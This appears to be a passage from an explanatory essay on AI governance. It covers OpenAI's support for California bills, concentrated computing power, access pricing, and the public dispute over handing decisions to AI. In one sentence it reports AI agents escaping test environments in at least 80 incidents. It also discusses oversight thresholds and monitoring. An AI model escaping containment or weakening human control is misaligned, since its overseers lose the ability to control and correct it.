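OpenAI has backed some binding rules. In August it supported a California law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report any loss of control over a model, and it asked the state to also require monitoring during development. In September it endorsed four more California bills, and Lehane admitted that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them. It has also paused training and held back a model. These decisions required OpenAI to give something up, so they are better evidence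 than a speech. But they were mostly voluntary, and the California attorney general doesn't want to rely on voluntary decisions. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that the attorney general wants a court to make OpenAI stop its agents from escaping test environments, after at least 80 incidents.

### Who owns the computers, and what access costs

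Computing power is even more concentrated than the ability to build models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large AI computing systems. Companies owned about 80% of the systems' computing power in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities shrank. About three quarters of the computing power was in the United States. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain.

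The Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi had raised this problem at the Security Council in 2025. In her briefing, published by the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, she said that when only a few have the resources to build AI and benefit from it, "we leave the rest of the world waiting at the door".

OpenAI rents most of the computers it uses. In October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which then owned about 27% of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owned about 26% and kept the right to appoint the board. A week later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, so Amazon was already a supplier when Altman talked about a new renaissance at its re:Invent conference. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies that signed the accord.

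Altman says OpenAI buys so much computing because it wants to make AI cheap for everyone. In March 2023, OpenAI charged developers $30 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) they fed into GPT-4. By July 2024, it charged 15 cents for the same amount of input to a smaller model that was nearly as good on many tests. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for free, and neither Renaissance patrons nor early factory owners offered anything comparable.

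The best access to AI costs much more than standard access. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a plan at $200 a month, ten times the price of its standard subscription, for people who wanted its strongest models with few limits. That is $2,400 a year, close to India's economic output per person at the time, which was about $2,700.

OpenAI does not sell access to everything it has. On the Navier–Stokes problem, it ran up to 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, enough to do about a century of one copy's work in 88 hours. Even a subscriber with access to the same model could not have run it at that scale.

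Open-weight models narrow the gap in ability more than the gap in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. OpenAI had released two that August, and the smaller one could run on a good laptop. A company that downloads such a model can keep using it even if OpenAI raises its prices or cuts it off, which makes Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power less serious. But the company still needs computers to run the model, and somebody who can afford one chip can't do what OpenAI did with thousands.

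Koopman is right to worry about patrons, but standards are only one way to create them. Companies already decide who can use their strongest models and how many copies each user can run, and they gained this control without a regulator's help. Good open-weight models and more suppliers of computing would weaken it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that people in Silicon Valley are increasingly considering, or even advocating, giving control to AI. EconoTimes reports that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agree this would be a "terrible idea", though they differ on how great the risk is and how to prevent it.

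A week later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that letting AI govern society differs from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

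The two companies' official positions are therefore much closer than they seemed in the argument. Some employees' views are worth knowing because those employees build the models, but their views aren't company policy. Altman also had a commercial reason to contrast his company with a rival.

Amodei's distinction is sound, but it gets harder to apply as people delegate more tasks to AI. A bank that lets AI decide on one loan has delegated a task. If every bank uses AI to decide on loans, and landlords and employers use it to choose tenants and staff, AI will have a large influence over how people live, even though nobody voted for it.

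In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

Perplexity, one proposed measure of progress, shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower score. The score can help show that a model has become more capable, but not whether people can still control it. OpenAI therefore wants other tests as well, starting with a test of how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not said where the first threshold should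 be or how a model would pass.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment that shares its title with the proposal, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal's changing limit a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a changing limit can still stop a company if someone outside the company enforces it. But until the limit has a number and an enforcer, OpenAI has committed itself to very little.

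Keeping people in control of AI wouldn't by itself stop a few of them from having most of the power. An AI that always obeys its owner makes the owner stronger, so preventing Altman's first danger, the loss of human control, could worsen his second, the concentration of power. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this. At the UN, Altman gave the job to governments "accountable to the people that they serve", but many UN member governments are not accountable to their people.
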